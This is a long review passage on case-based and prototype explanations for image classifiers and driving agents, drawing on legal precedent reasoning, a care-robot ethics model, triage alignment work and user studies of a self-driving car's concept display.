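The original ProtoPNet paper, *This Looks Like That*, reported that the image patches nearest to a prototype generally show the same concept, such as the heads of albatrosses. In *PIP-Net*, Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues use a toy example to explain why this can fail. Two cartoon children are happy if the picture contains a sun or a dog, and sad if it contains neither. A network trained to tell the happy pictures from the sad ones may learn a single prototype for both the sun and the dog, because its training encourages images of the same class to share prototypes. Someone shown the dog as the prototype would be baffled when it matches a sun.

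To measure the problem, Nauta and colleagues took the ten patches most similar to each prototype in photographs of birds and calculated how often they contained the same body part. The average was 0.46 for ProtoPNet, 0.36 for ProtoPool and 0.14 for ProtoTree. Nauta and colleagues designed a competing network, but the data set already included the locations of the body parts, which leaves less room for bias.

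Some prototypes don't show a relevant object. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on images of simple three-dimensional shapes. For one class, every prototype showed the background, but the network's accuracy was still high. A braking prototype that responds to a patch of grass could also work well on familiar tracks, even though the passenger looks at the road in the picture instead of the grass.

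### Why an agent shouldn't always agree with the eye

Unlike a bird's species, the right action often depends on what happens next. Two images of a road may look identical except for a few pixels at the top, where one road begins to bend sharply. An agent that judged them by overall appearance would treat them as the same and might brake too late. Conversely, the hole and the pipe in Super Mario Bros. look different but both require a jump, which is why Ragodos and colleagues wanted ProtoX to capture more than visual similarity.

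*Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines similarity by behaviour instead of appearance. In its policy similarity metric, two states are close if the best actions are similar both now and later. Without randomness, and with one continuous control, the distance between states $x$ and $y$ is:

$$d(x,y)=|\pi^*(x)-\pi^*(y)|+\gamma\,d(x',y')$$

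Here $\pi^*$ gives the best action, $x'$ and $y'$ are the states that follow, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later differences count less. Suppose the car shouldn't brake on either straight now, but a moment later it should brake at 0.8 on one and not at all on the other. If the best actions are the same from then on and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the distance is 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, although the two images are almost identical. If the best actions at a hole and at a pipe match at every step, the distance between them is zero, however different they look.

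Other definitions use rewards. *PAMD* (2026) describes a family of them in which two states are similar if they yield similar immediate rewards and lead to similar next states. The 2021 paper objects that rewards can differ between states where the best behaviour is the same, and match where it differs.

Researchers designed these measures to help agents learn, not to explain actions to people. But the measures show that Hoffmann and colleagues' standard is too strict for agents. If an agent's judgment of similarity always matched a person's first impression, the agent would miss differences that matter and fail to use what it had learned about holes when it reached a pipe. The passenger needs to know in what way the two states are alike.

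### What tests on agents have measured

There seems to be no published study in which people rate an agent's matches the way Davoodi and colleagues' participants rated classifiers' matches. Vamshi and Yang asked people how well each of the racing car's prototype pictures represented its action. That is comparable to the first column of the table above, not the second.

A recent classifier study could be adapted for agents. In *DisParQ* (2026), 120 participants saw a prototype next to a new image with four marked regions, and chose the region that the model had matched to the prototype, or "none of the above". Researchers could replace the regions with four recorded bends and ask passengers which one the car's similarity function places closest to the stored bend. If passengers did no better than chance, they would be learning little about the match from the picture.

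Automatic measures take less work than asking people. *Engram Memory Network* (2026), which concerns an image classifier, uses two formulas to approximate human judgements of visual similarity, because asking people wasn't feasible at the scale required. The same formulas could check thousands of an agent's matches, but they would probably mark the match between the hole and the pipe as a mistake.

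An agent's behaviour can also reveal how it judges similarity. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models how training an agent to seek one object changes its preference for others. The fitted model measures the similarity between objects and how much each feature counts towards it. For example, if an agent trained to seek a red ball came to prefer red cubes to blue balls, colour would count for more than shape. A person who groups the objects by shape could be told about this difference before reading any explanations.

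For agents built on language models, the stored cases are text, but the problem is much the same. The game-playing agent in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) compares descriptions of game positions, but its encoder processes only the first 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). Any later detail can't affect the match, though a person comparing the full descriptions would consider it. One version of the agent also reserves about half of its eight places for retrieved cases for those with good outcomes and half for the rest, so it may select a case because of its outcome when a more similar one was available.

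*From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (2026) describes two memories that a person would probably call nearly identical. An agent in a simulated room had to look at an alarm clock under a lamp. Both memories had the same starting observation, available actions and original action. In one, the hint presented going to the desk as the next step, while in the other, it presented this as already done. The first memory made the agent more likely to go to the desk, and the second made it favour looking instead. This is a single case study, but it suggests that overall resemblance may be a poor guide to a memory's effect.

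*D'BEAST* (2026) tests whether the experiences cited in an explanation mattered to the agent's decision. It explains a driving agent's choice by the agent's bad experiences with the alternative, then checks whether the agent would choose that alternative without them. As a comparison, it removes the same number of other bad experiences at random. An explanation could pass this test even if a passenger couldn't see what the cited experiences have in common with the road ahead.

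### Making the matches look right

Nauta and colleagues designed PIP-Net, an image classifier, to keep the sun and the dog apart. Before it learns any classes, PIP-Net sees two altered versions of each image, changed in ways that a person would still consider the same picture. Every patch receives a share for each prototype, and the shares add up to one. Training then reduces

$$L_A=-\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w}\log\left(z'_{h,w}\cdot z''_{h,w}\right)$$

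where $z'_{h,w}$ and $z''_{h,w}$ are the shares for the same patch in the two versions, and $HW$ is the number of patches. With two prototypes, shares of (1, 0) in both versions give a loss of zero. If the shares are (0.9, 0.1) in one version and (0.1, 0.9) in the other, the loss is 1.71. The network therefore learns to assign each patch clearly to one prototype and to keep that assignment when the image changes slightly. A second loss prevents it from assigning every patch to the same prototype.

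The best-performing version of PIP-Net had an average purity of 0.93, compared with 0.46 for ProtoPNet. Part of the gain came from a newer type of encoder, but with the same type as ProtoPNet's, PIP-Net still had a purity of 0.65. Purity only measures whether the patches contain the same body part, so even when it is high, a reader might think a match is based on the shape of a wing when it is based on the colour.

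Anyone using this method for an agent would have to choose the altered images carefully, because mirroring a left turn reverses the steering it needs, whereas mirroring a bird doesn't change its species. PIP-Net would also tend to give the hole and the pipe separate prototypes, since no small change turns one into the other. That might make the explanation clearer, because each prototype would look coherent and the agent could link both to jumping, but there would be more prototypes to read.

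*Improving Prototypical Visual Explanations with Reward Reweighing, Reselection, and Retraining* (Li, Netzorg and colleagues, 2024) presents R3, a method for correcting an already trained network using people's preferences. R3 starts with 500 ratings of how well ProtoPNet's prototypes match particular photographs. A second network learns from these ratings to predict which of two matches people would rate higher, and it was right 90% of the time on new pairs. R3 uses these predictions to adjust poor prototypes and replace the worst, then retrains the classifier.

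Retraining is essential. With one encoder, correcting the prototypes lowered accuracy from 77.6% to 50.4%, and retraining raised it to 79.6%. Across six set-ups, the average predicted rating rose from 0.47 to 0.60. That increase is weak evidence on its own, because R3 had optimized the prototypes for those same predictions. A more independent measure, the overlap between the strongest matches and the bird, rose from 73.2% to 86.8%. R3 therefore seems good at moving prototypes from the background to the bird.

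It is less suited to the sun-and-dog problem. People rated one photograph at a time, so a prototype that matches a head in one photograph and a wing in the next could get good ratings for both. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) addresses this by splitting a prototype when the patches that match it form separate groups.

Li and colleagues also acknowledge that people may penalize features that confuse them but help the network, such as texture. This risk is greater for agents. If raters who had never played Super Mario Bros. gave the hole and the pipe a low score, R3 would push the agent to treat them as unrelated.

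### Naming what matched

A caption could show the passenger which features made the two states similar. According to Li and colleagues, an earlier addition to ProtoPNet showed users how much a prototype depended on certain image attributes. For the racing car, a program could change one feature at a time and recalculate the similarity. Suppose the similarity to the stored bend is 2.3, and that it falls to 2.2 when the program straightens the road in the image but to 0.7 when the program lowers the speed indicator. The caption should then give speed as the main reason for the match.

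This would correct the passenger's mistake from the beginning of the section without changing how the car drives. The match between the hole and the pipe would also be easier to accept if the caption said that both are obstacles to jump over. But someone has to choose the features to test, and a list without "camera" or "image compression" would miss those clues. Features can overlap, and straightening the road might also create an image unlike anything the encoder has seen, which alone could lower the similarity.

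*Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a way to choose the features. It selects concepts that people can understand by their relevance to the agent's decisions. Those concepts would be a sensible starting list for captions, though a concept that matters to the decision may have little to do with why two particular states matched.

### When nothing stored is close

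Even a person who knows which features count can't tell from two pictures how strong the match is. Many displays show each prototype's share of the total similarity, because a percentage is easier to read than a raw score. Suppose the car compares two different scenes with its stored right and left turns, using PW-Net's formula with $\varepsilon$ = 0.01:

| Scene | Similarity to right turn | Similarity to left turn | Shares | Squared distances |
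|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bend | 2.0 | 1.0 | 67% and 33% | 0.14 and 0.57 |
| Unfamiliar scene | 0.02 | 0.01 | 67% and 33% | 49 and 98 |

The screen looks the same in both scenes, although no stored case is close to the second. With weights of +1 and −1, PW-Net would steer at tanh(1.0) = 0.76 in the first scene and 0.01 in the second, so the shares don't explain the difference in steering. In an agent that divides the similarities by their total before choosing an action, the shares would describe the calculation correctly, and the agent would act as decisively in the unfamiliar scene as in the first.

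Other ways of rescaling have similar faults. Davoodi and colleagues set the best match to 100% and scaled the others relative to it, because raw scores might mean nothing to participants. With this method, both scenes would show 100% and 50%. A softmax distinguishes the scenes, giving 73% and 27% for the ordinary bend and about 50% each for the unfamiliar scene. But two excellent matches with similarities of 3.00 and 2.99 would also get about 50% each, the same as the unfamiliar scene.

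The display should therefore include the raw similarity and a reference point, such as the usual range on familiar roads. Below a chosen threshold, it could show "no similar case". PIP-Net can do this for images because its class scores stay near zero when it finds no relevant prototype. Nauta and colleagues set its thresholds so that it accepted 95% of familiar images. After training on cats and dogs, it wrongly accepted 0.9% of car photographs but 12.9% of bird photographs.

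Unfamiliar images are harder to detect when they resemble familiar ones. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on 150 bird species and used the distance to the nearest prototype to detect unfamiliar images. They measured the result with AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar image is further from its nearest prototype than a random familiar one, so guessing would score 50%. The score was 95.8% when the unfamiliar images were house numbers, but only 69.1% when they were birds of 50 other species. An unfamiliar kind of bend is probably closer to the second case, because it would still resemble familiar bends.

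The threshold also causes false alarms. If it accepts 95% of familiar states, it will flag about 50 of them in a drive of 1,000 steps, and passengers may start to ignore the message. Lowering the threshold would reduce the false alarms but leave more unfamiliar scenes unflagged. The raw similarity still comes from the agent's encoder, so if the encoder doesn't register ice, an icy bend can get a high similarity to a dry one, and no threshold will flag it.

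## When is resemblance to a past case a good reason to act?

An explanation of a decision describes what led to it, while a justification gives reasons why it was right. "The car braked because this bend resembles an earlier one" can be a faithful explanation even if braking was a bad decision. A passenger who understands why the car matched the two bends may therefore still ask whether it should have braked.

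A stored case justifies the present action only if the stored action was good in its own situation and the present situation does not differ in any relevant way. If the original driver braked too late at the stored bend and slid onto the grass, a close match is a reason to do something else. If braking worked there on a dry road but the present road is icy, the earlier success is a poor reason to brake, even if the bends otherwise match.

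Most differences between a past case and the present one don't matter, such as a change in the colour of the grass, but some do, such as a layer of ice. The hard part is telling which are relevant. Legal scholars have worked this out most fully, because courts are supposed to decide similar cases similarly and the losing side always has a motive to look for a difference.

### Arguing from a precedent

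In the 1980s Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley developed HYPO, a program that builds arguments from past cases in US trade-secret law. In such cases, the plaintiff claims that the defendant misused confidential information. The defendant may reply that the information was available elsewhere, or that the defendant developed it independently.

Everyday resemblance is little help in deciding whether a past case is relevant. In *HYPO'S Legacy*, Bench-Capon describes a line of cases in which a scaffold, an elevator, a bottle of aerated water and a coffee urn all counted as relevantly similar to a car, because each was dangerous but did not look it. HYPO therefore compares cases on 13 "dimensions", or legally relevant aspects, such as the number of outsiders to whom the plaintiff disclosed the secret. Each dimension has a direction, so more disclosures always weaken the plaintiff's position.

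HYPO's arguments have three steps, which Bench-Capon illustrates with *USM v Marson*, a dispute about the manufacture of rivets:

1. The plaintiff cites a similar case that a plaintiff won. HYPO chooses *Space Aero v Darling*, which shares three dimensions with the dispute.
2. The defendant distinguishes that case by pointing to a difference that matters. USM had disclosed secrets to outsiders, and the plaintiff in *Space Aero* had not. The defendant also cites counterexamples, *Automated Systems* and *Crown Industries*, which defendants won.
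3. The plaintiff answers. It can distinguish the counterexamples, or show that its weakness isn't fatal by finding a plaintiff who disclosed just as much and still won.

HYPO ranks one case above another only if the first shares with the dispute every dimension that the second does, plus at least one more. *Automated Systems* shares only two dimensions with the dispute, but *Space Aero* lacks at least one of them, so HYPO doesn't rank *Automated Systems* lower and it is still a fair counterexample. A program that counted matches would rank it below *Space Aero*.

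Bench-Capon gives two reasons why HYPO doesn't simply find the nearest case. Lawyers don't reason that way, and HYPO's 33 cases were too few for statistical methods. An agent with thousands of recordings doesn't have that shortage, but the first reason still applies if the aim is to give people reasons they can dispute.

Ashley and Vincent Aleven later built CATO, which teaches law students to distinguish cases. It replaces dimensions with factors, which are either present or absent and always favour the same side. A defendant can distinguish a plaintiff's precedent only by pointing to a factor for the defendant that appears only in the present case, or a factor for the plaintiff that appears only in the precedent. Any other difference strengthens the plaintiff's position or leaves it unchanged.

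Students also learn to downplay a distinction. If the earlier defendant bribed an employee and the present one used deception, the missing bribe hardly matters, because bribery and deception are both questionable ways to get information.

### When an old decision settles a new one

In 2011 John Horty gave an exact rule for when a precedent settles a new case. The rule formalizes a fortiori reasoning, the idea that if the reasons for a decision were strong enough last time, even stronger reasons must be enough now. *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* (van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2024) develops the rule and applies it to machine-learning data.

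Suppose an action was right in a past case with factors $F^+$ for it and $F^-$ against it. A new case has factors $N^+$ for the action and $N^-$ against it. The precedent "forces" the action if

$$F^+ \subseteq N^+ \quad\text{and}\quad N^- \subseteq F^-$$

The new case must have every factor that supported the action before, and no factor against it that wasn't there before. Here is how that works for braking:

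| Situation | For braking | Against braking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past case | a: sharp bend, b: high speed | c: car close behind | Braking was right |
| Obstacle ahead | a, b, d: obstacle | c | Must brake |
| Icy bend | a, b | c, e: ice | Not settled |
| Slow approach | a | c | Not settled |

The rule allows braking on the icy bend, but someone can distinguish the past case by pointing to the ice, so the decision needs another reason. Adding the obstacle to the icy bend wouldn't settle the decision, because the rule gives no way to weigh d against e.

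Horty also proposed the "reason model", described in *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022), in which a precedent includes the factors that the judge considered sufficient for the outcome. If the record states that the sharp bend alone outweighed the car behind, the precedent also settles the slow approach. But a recording of a drive shows only what the driver did, not why. Van Woerkom and colleagues use the simpler model because training examples don't come with reasons.

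Their formulation also handles quantities. In their example, a program classifies people as having a high or low risk of reoffending, where risk is assumed to rise with the number of past offences and fall with age. If a 30-year-old with 5 past offences counts as high-risk, a 24-year-old with 10 must too.

### What a similarity score leaves out

A similarity score measures how much two cases differ, but not whether the difference strengthens or weakens the reason to act. Suppose braking was right at 80 km/h on a bend with a radius of 50 metres. A new bend at 78 km/h with a radius of 52 metres is almost identical but slightly easier in both respects, so the a fortiori rule doesn't determine whether to brake. The rule does require braking at 120 km/h on a bend with a radius of 25 metres, yet a similarity function would rank this bend lower because it is very different from the original. Braking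 at 78 km/h would probably still be right, and similarity is a sensible basis for that guess, but the argument for braking at 120 km/h is much stronger.

Direction also affects which cases are worth storing. If braking was right at 60 km/h on the 50-metre bend, the case at 80 km/h adds nothing, since the slower case already forces the same outcome. Van Woerkom and colleagues call a case a landmark if no other case forces its outcome, and they prove that the landmarks alone force everything that the full collection does. They also applied the rule to data on COMPAS, a US program that scores people's risk of reoffending. A relatively small number of landmarks forced the outcome of almost all the other cases.

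Landmarks are nearly the opposite of prototypes. A designer who wants a clear example of when to brake would choose an obvious hairpin, but that example justifies braking only at bends that are at least as demanding. The gentlest bend where braking was still right justifies braking at many more bends, though a passenger might not see at once why the car braked there.

A search for the nearest case can also hide counterexamples. In an example from van Woerkom and colleagues, a 40-year-old with three past offences is classed as high-risk and a 35-year-old with five as low-risk. Under their assumptions these decisions contradict each other, so either one is wrong or a factor is missing. A new person may then fall under both precedents. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) has a similar example from trade-secret law and concludes that the facts alone leave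 the new case's outcome uncertain. A nearest-case search would return one of the two precedents without showing the conflict. An agent that adds up good and bad outcomes does count the cases against an action, but a user would have to see the separate terms of the sum to know about those cases.

Finally, a numerical similarity score is hard to dispute. A passenger can't sensibly argue that a similarity of 2.3 should have been 1.9, but can point out that the road is icy. A contribution to the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2021) models how such an objection changes a legal argument. If others could reverse-engineer the information, the defendant can cite the *Yokana* case, but that argument is only presumptive. If the defendant also knew that the information was confidential, the plaintiff can cite *American Precision* as a counterexample, which is a conclusive argument in the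 model.

### Someone has to name the factors

These advantages depend on people defining the factors. CATO does not use the raw facts of a dispute, so an analyst first settles part of the argument by deciding which of 26 factors apply. Bench-Capon notes that this also means deciding where a dimension stops favouring the plaintiff.

For the racing car, someone would have to convert each image into factors such as "sharp bend" and "high speed". A neural network could do this, but then a passenger would have to trust the network's labels. A missing factor is also dangerous. If ice isn't on the list, the rule requires braking on the icy bend, with no allowance for doubt.

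The rule also depends on each factor favouring the same side whatever else is true. Van Woerkom and colleagues repeat Prakken and Sartor's counterexample, in which rain and heat may each be a reason not to go jogging but together might be a reason to go. When factors interact like this, the rule can force the wrong decision.

Even with perfect factors, Van Woerkom and colleagues prove that no finite collection of cases can settle every combination of age and past offences. For example, no precedent decides the risk of someone who is older than everyone classified as high-risk and has more offences than everyone classified as low-risk. A court can take its time over such a case, but a car has to do something at every moment, so it would need another method for unsettled situations.

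### A care robot with a principle learned from cases

An agent can fill some of these gaps by learning a general principle from its cases. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) describes a robot that helps an elderly person. Each of its training cases compares two actions. Ethicists agreed on how far each action satisfied or violated certain duties, and on which action was preferable. A learning program then found a principle that fits all their judgements.

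The principle is a list of ten clauses. Each clause specifies how much better one action must be than another on each duty, or how much worse it may be, to count as preferable.

Suppose the robot has reminded a patient to take medication, the patient has refused, and the robot's battery is full. A decision tree scores each possible action on seven duties. These are the four actions that satisfy at least one duty, with the four duties on which their scores differ or aren't zero:

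| Action | Stay ready | Prevent harm | Do good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the patient that it will notify an overseer | 0 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify the overseer | 0 | +1 | −1 | −2 |
| Recharge | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Go and wait for a task | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The robot warns the patient. Warning is preferable to notifying because it violates autonomy less and is equal on everything else. Another clause makes it preferable to recharging and to waiting. Under that clause, an action is preferable if it is at least 1 point better at preventing harm, at most 2 points worse at doing good, and within limits on two other duties. Warning is 2 points better than waiting at preventing harm and 2 points worse at doing good, which is the most the clause allows.

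The clauses obey the a fortiori rule. If a clause covers one comparison, it also covers any comparison in which the preferred action does at least as well on every duty. A clause can also cover comparisons that no ethicist judged and no single precedent decides. The robot can therefore act in more situations, but the principle may generalize wrongly.

Liao and colleagues represent the choice as a set of arguments that can attack each other. The argument for warning, together with the clause about harm, defeats the argument for recharging. They prove that the actions this method accepts are exactly the ones the agent could choose. They do not report testing whether patients or carers find the arguments useful.

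The method also allows objections to the facts. In another example, the robot's sensors report that the battery is both low and fully charged, and that it is faulty. The system rejects "fully charged" and keeps "low". Recharging now scores 2 for readiness instead of 1, but the robot still warns the patient.

These explanations cite duties and clauses rather than cases. Liao and colleagues leave the link between the principle and its training cases to future work. A carer could learn that preventing harm outweighed respecting autonomy, but not which of the ethicists' judgements led the robot to weigh them that way. Without knowing the past cases, a carer who disagreed could not argue that the present one differs from them.

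### Matching a person when experts disagree

The care robot relies on cases where ethicists agree, but experts often disagree about battlefield triage, where medics decide whom to treat first. The US defence research agency DARPA funds a programme on this problem. The programme aims to build algorithms that match the decision-making attributes of trusted humans, according to *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024). Drexel University's *Drexel Joins DARPA Effort to Develop AI Algorithm* describes the subject as "human off-the-loop" decisions, so the algorithms are meant to do more than advise. By contrast, Grumbach, Winzig and Bergmann (2024) propose case-based support for the dispatchers who answer emergency calls, so a person could still reject a bad precedent before anyone acts on it.

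*Algorithmic Decision-Making in Difficult Scenarios* (Rauch, Addison and colleagues) outlines a case-based system for DARPA's programme. Each justification would state the situation, the factors for and against a decision, and each factor's weight in that situation. This resembles a legal argument, except that the weights let the system trade one factor against another. The paper describes a design and gives no results.

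In 2024 Matthew Molineaux and colleagues published a triage algorithm from the same project. Mainali, Sureshbabu and colleagues (2025), in *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices*, rebuilt it to choose insurance plans. Each stored case links a choice to the risk tolerance of someone who would make it, on a scale from 0 (very cautious) to 1. For each plan available in a new decision, the program retrieves the most similar stored choices and averages their risk tolerances. It then picks the plan whose average is closest to the risk tolerance of the person it is meant to match.

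Suppose the target risk tolerance is 0.5. One plan resembles a stored choice with a risk tolerance of 0.4 and, less closely, another with 0.9. If their weights are 0.8 and 0.2, the weighted average is 0.5 and the program picks that plan. An accurate explanation would be "people with your attitude to risk choose plans like this". The stored cases don't record whether those people were later glad of their choice.

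The program matched the target's choice 89.2% of the time, compared with 89.5% for a method using the language model GPT-5 and 89.2% for one using GPT-4. It did better than the language models on the target with moderate risk tolerance. But the three targets were invented, and a neural network estimated the risk tolerance behind each choice. The accuracy also measures how well each method imitated the targets, not whether the plans were good, because each test question had a separate correct answer for each target. The same plan could be correct for the risk-taker and wrong for the cautious person on the same question.

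Imitation is a reasonable goal when people choose insurance for themselves, because their attitude to risk is part of what makes a plan right for them. It is harder to defend in triage, where the medic's attitude to risk affects what happens to somebody else. The best argument for imitating the medic is that when experts disagree, there may be no better standard than the judgement of a medic whom others trust and can hold responsible. That would justify letting the algorithm decide in the medic's place, but it wouldn't show that any particular decision was right.

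*Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2024) prompts a language model to review similar triage decisions by other experts and let them influence its own, without looking for identical matches. The model then has to judge which differences matter, but it prints only a 1 or a 2 for each decision, so a reader can't see which differences it considered.

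### Consistent but wrong

Prototypes taken from a trained driver, like those of Dobravec and Žabkar, are only as correct as that driver. A match shows that the present action is consistent with the driver's past behaviour, but not that the behaviour was right.

Suppose a driver brakes ten metres too late at every bend. Each stored case accurately records the late braking, and each new bend matches a stored one. Van Woerkom and colleagues measure how well a collection of cases follows its own precedents by the percentage of cases that no other case contradicts. This driver's cases could score 100% even though the driver braked too late in all of them.

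The same check can still reveal some mistakes. If the driver braked at 80 km/h on a 50-metre bend but not at 90 km/h on a 40-metre one, and the second case had no new factor against braking, at least one of those decisions was wrong, though the check doesn't show which.

Van Woerkom (2024), in *A Fortiori Case Based Reasoning From Theory to Data*, reports that supporters of example-based explanations value training examples as a "gold standard" for the black box. Another agent's recordings don't automatically deserve that status. If the past decisions are biased, treating them as precedents requires later decisions to follow the same bias.

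Recording how each case turned out helps, but a single result is weak evidence. A driver can take a blind bend on the wrong side of the road and happen to meet nobody. The recording also doesn't show what would have happened if the driver had done something else. In a simulator, researchers could restart the car at the stored bend many times, with and without braking, and compare the average rewards. If braking did clearly better, they would have good evidence that it was right at that bend. They would still need to check the present bend for relevant differences, because success on a dry road doesn't show that braking is right on ice.

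## Do these explanations help people predict what an agent will do?

An explanation can be useful even when the agent's action was wrong, as long as it helps people predict what the agent will do next. For example, if a car always brakes ten metres too late, a passenger who can foresee this can take over in time. Researchers have tested whether explanations do this using prototypes in a racing game and a display in a real car, though the car's display names types of scene instead of showing stored scenes.

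### Early studies asked for opinions

The first studies of case-based explanation looked at programs that weren't agents, and they measured what people thought of the explanations. In the blood-alcohol study by Cunningham, Doyle and Loughrey, for example, people preferred cases to rules. But someone can find a case convincing without being able to tell what the program would predict for another drinker.

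People may like case-based explanations less when the decision is about a person. Binns and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, asked people how just they found automated decisions, such as those on loans, and case-based explanations raised concerns about fairness. A refused applicant may object that the bank should look at their own finances, not at whether somebody similar repaid. The style of explanation mattered mainly when people could compare several styles.

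Professionals who use such tools have made a similar objection. According to MIT LIDS's *Making machine learning more useful to high stakes decision makers*, more than 90% of the call screeners in one project found it useful to see details of the case they were screening. The screeners disliked a display that compared it with other cases because they feared it could lead to decisions based on past cases instead of the current report. The researchers had expected that display to increase trust.

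The fairness objection matters less for a racing car because a bend in the road can't be treated unfairly. The screeners' worry still applies, since a passenger looking at a picture of a dry bend may overlook ice on the current one.

### Foreseeing crashes in a racing game

Kenny, Tucker and Shah report that, in a user study, PW-Net led to better trust calibration and task performance than standard interpretability methods or a black box. Trust is well calibrated when people rely on an agent in situations it handles well and doubt it in situations it doesn't. The comparison with other methods is valuable because almost any information about an agent might be better than none.

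Vamshi and Yang ran a similar study with their automatically selected prototypes. They showed two groups of 25 people the same 20 scenes from Car Racing. The car drove safely in the ten scenes from the ordinary game and failed in the ten from a modified game with new types of road and red obstacles. One group saw the prototype pictures for each action. The other read that the car had learned from millions of simulations to finish the track as fast as possible, and that no explanation was available. For each scene, people rated on a five-point scale whether the car would drive safely.

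In the ordinary scenes, the two groups gave similar ratings. In the modified scenes, people with prototypes gave more accurate ratings, while people without them tended to overestimate the car's safety. The similar ratings in the ordinary scenes suggest that seeing the prototypes didn't simply make people suspicious of the car everywhere.

The design leaves open a simpler explanation, though. Every unfamiliar scene ended in failure and every familiar one ended well, so a person could get all 20 right with the rule "if it looks unusual, the car will fail". The prototypes show what an ordinary track looks like, which makes a red obstacle stand out. Any four pictures of normal driving might have helped as much, even if they had nothing to do with how the car chose its actions.

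A better test would include unfamiliar scenes that the car handles and familiar ones where it crashes. If the car handled half of the unfamiliar scenes, someone who predicted a crash in every unfamiliar scene would be right about only half of them. To do better, they would have to work out which red obstacles the car treats like something it knows. Showing another group ordinary pictures that play no part in the car's decisions would test whether the prototypes themselves matter.

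Vamshi and Yang also asked only whether the car would be safe. Somebody could correctly expect a crash without knowing whether the car would brake too late or steer the wrong way, and a passenger who wants to take over needs to know which. They report no significance test for the difference between the groups. With 25 people in each group, a study can reliably detect only a large effect, of about 0.8 standard deviations.

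It is also unclear which policy people were predicting. Vamshi and Yang describe one group as interacting with PW-Net, but also say they evaluated the original pre-trained driver on both kinds of track for the study. If the original network was driving, the prototypes didn't produce the failures, and people learned about that network from pictures that belong to PW-Net.

The researchers could have given the control group useful information about the agent's performance instead of a statement that no explanation existed. In the Pong experiment on critical states, Huang and colleagues told their baseline group that the program wins 95% of its games. Such information takes almost no effort to provide. If being told "this car fails on most tracks with red obstacles" helped people as much as seeing four prototypes, it would be hard to justify using the prototypes as a warning system.

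The number of pictures may matter too, since viewers saw only one prototype per action. In a study of image classifiers, *This Looks Like Those* (2023), people who saw several examples of each prototype scored 62.1%, while people who saw ProtoPNet's explanations scored 51.5%, not significantly better than guessing. Showing a passenger two or three left-hand bends that differ in everything except sharpness might help in the same way.

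### A self-driving car that names the scene

The most thorough evidence comes from the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), which applies the idea behind PW-Net to a much larger system. Researchers at MIT and the self-driving company Motional installed it in a real car. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram et al., 2026) describes its design and tests.

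The car's original planner first generates 146 possible paths. It then combines each path with an encoding of the scene, which gives a list of numbers $z_i$ for path $i$. A reward layer scores each list by how closely the path resembles what a human would drive, and the car follows the path with the highest score. The planner learned this scoring from 80 hours of expert driving.

CW-Net leaves the first two steps alone and replaces the reward layer with two new parts. A classifier $C$ scores each path on eight or ten concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". A new reward layer $R'$ then ranks the paths from those concept scores and nothing else:

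$$\hat\tau=\arg\max_{\tau_i}\,R'\big(C(z_i)\big)$$

The two parts train together. The classifier learns from up to three million scenes labeled with the concepts, while the reward layer learns to choose the path the original planner chose. In simulation, the new planner's driving results differed from the original's by less than 1% on every measure.

CW-Net's concepts are types of scene, not stored cases. Kenny and colleagues describe the method as rooted in case-based reasoning, and it is similar in that "approaching stopped vehicle" stands for all the training scenes with that label, but CW-Net never retrieves one of those scenes. In a 2024 preprint with the same title, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues contrast scene types with stored prototypes and concede that the network can't explain why a scene matched its type. PW-Net does give a passenger a stored example of a bend to compare with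 the road. But a CW-Net label names the feature that is supposed to matter, as long as the classifier applies the label roughly as a driver would.

### Which concept made the car brake?

Kenny and colleagues call CW-Net's explanations causally faithful, because the concept scores are the only input to the layer that ranks the paths. That is true of the full set of scores, but a driver will probably look at one label. Suppose the car is choosing between two paths with these scores:

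| Path | Approaching stopped vehicle | Stop |
|---|---|---|
| Brake to a halt | 91% | 95% |
| Drive on | 90% | 5% |

The screen shows the chosen path's scores, so the driver sees 91% for "approaching stopped vehicle" and assumes that is why the car braked. But both paths score almost the same on that concept. They differ on "stop", which only describes the braking itself. The driver is right if the reward layer ranks stopping higher only when a stopped vehicle seems to be near, but it might rank stopping higher regardless. An engineer could find out by lowering the "approaching stopped vehicle" score for every path and checking whether the car still brakes.

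This worry is plausible because, in the model behind two of the three track events, five of the eight concepts describe the car's own movement (left, right, straight, stop and slow). An explanation that cites one of these concepts comes close to restating the action it is supposed to explain.

The labels also often describe the scene incorrectly. On scenes held back from training, the concepts had an average precision of 23% and an average recall of 77%. If a concept with those figures applied to 100 scenes, the classifier would flag 77 of them, plus about 258 scenes where the concept didn't apply. Results varied widely between concepts. "Slow" had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.82, while the score for "close to cyclist" was near zero.

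Kenny and colleagues argue that inaccurate concepts can be especially useful because they show what the planner can't tell apart. A driver would want to know if the planner couldn't distinguish red traffic lights from green ones. The argument works when the concept scores determine the path, since a false "approaching stopped vehicle" is then an error in the car's decision. It also means that the driver has to treat the display as a report on the planner, not the road.

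### Three surprises on the test track

Kenny and colleagues drove the car on a private track with a safety driver, a support engineer and a researcher on board. They planned only the outline of each day and waited for the car to do something odd. The driver thought aloud before and after considering the explanation, and predicted what the car would do if something changed.

The car first surprised the driver by repeatedly stopping just before a zone where pedestrians are picked up and dropped off. The driver thought the zone was the reason. But the display showed a high score for "close to another vehicle", meaning within three metres, and there were parked cars nearby. The driver manually moved the car further from them and switched self-driving back on. The score fell and the car drove off.

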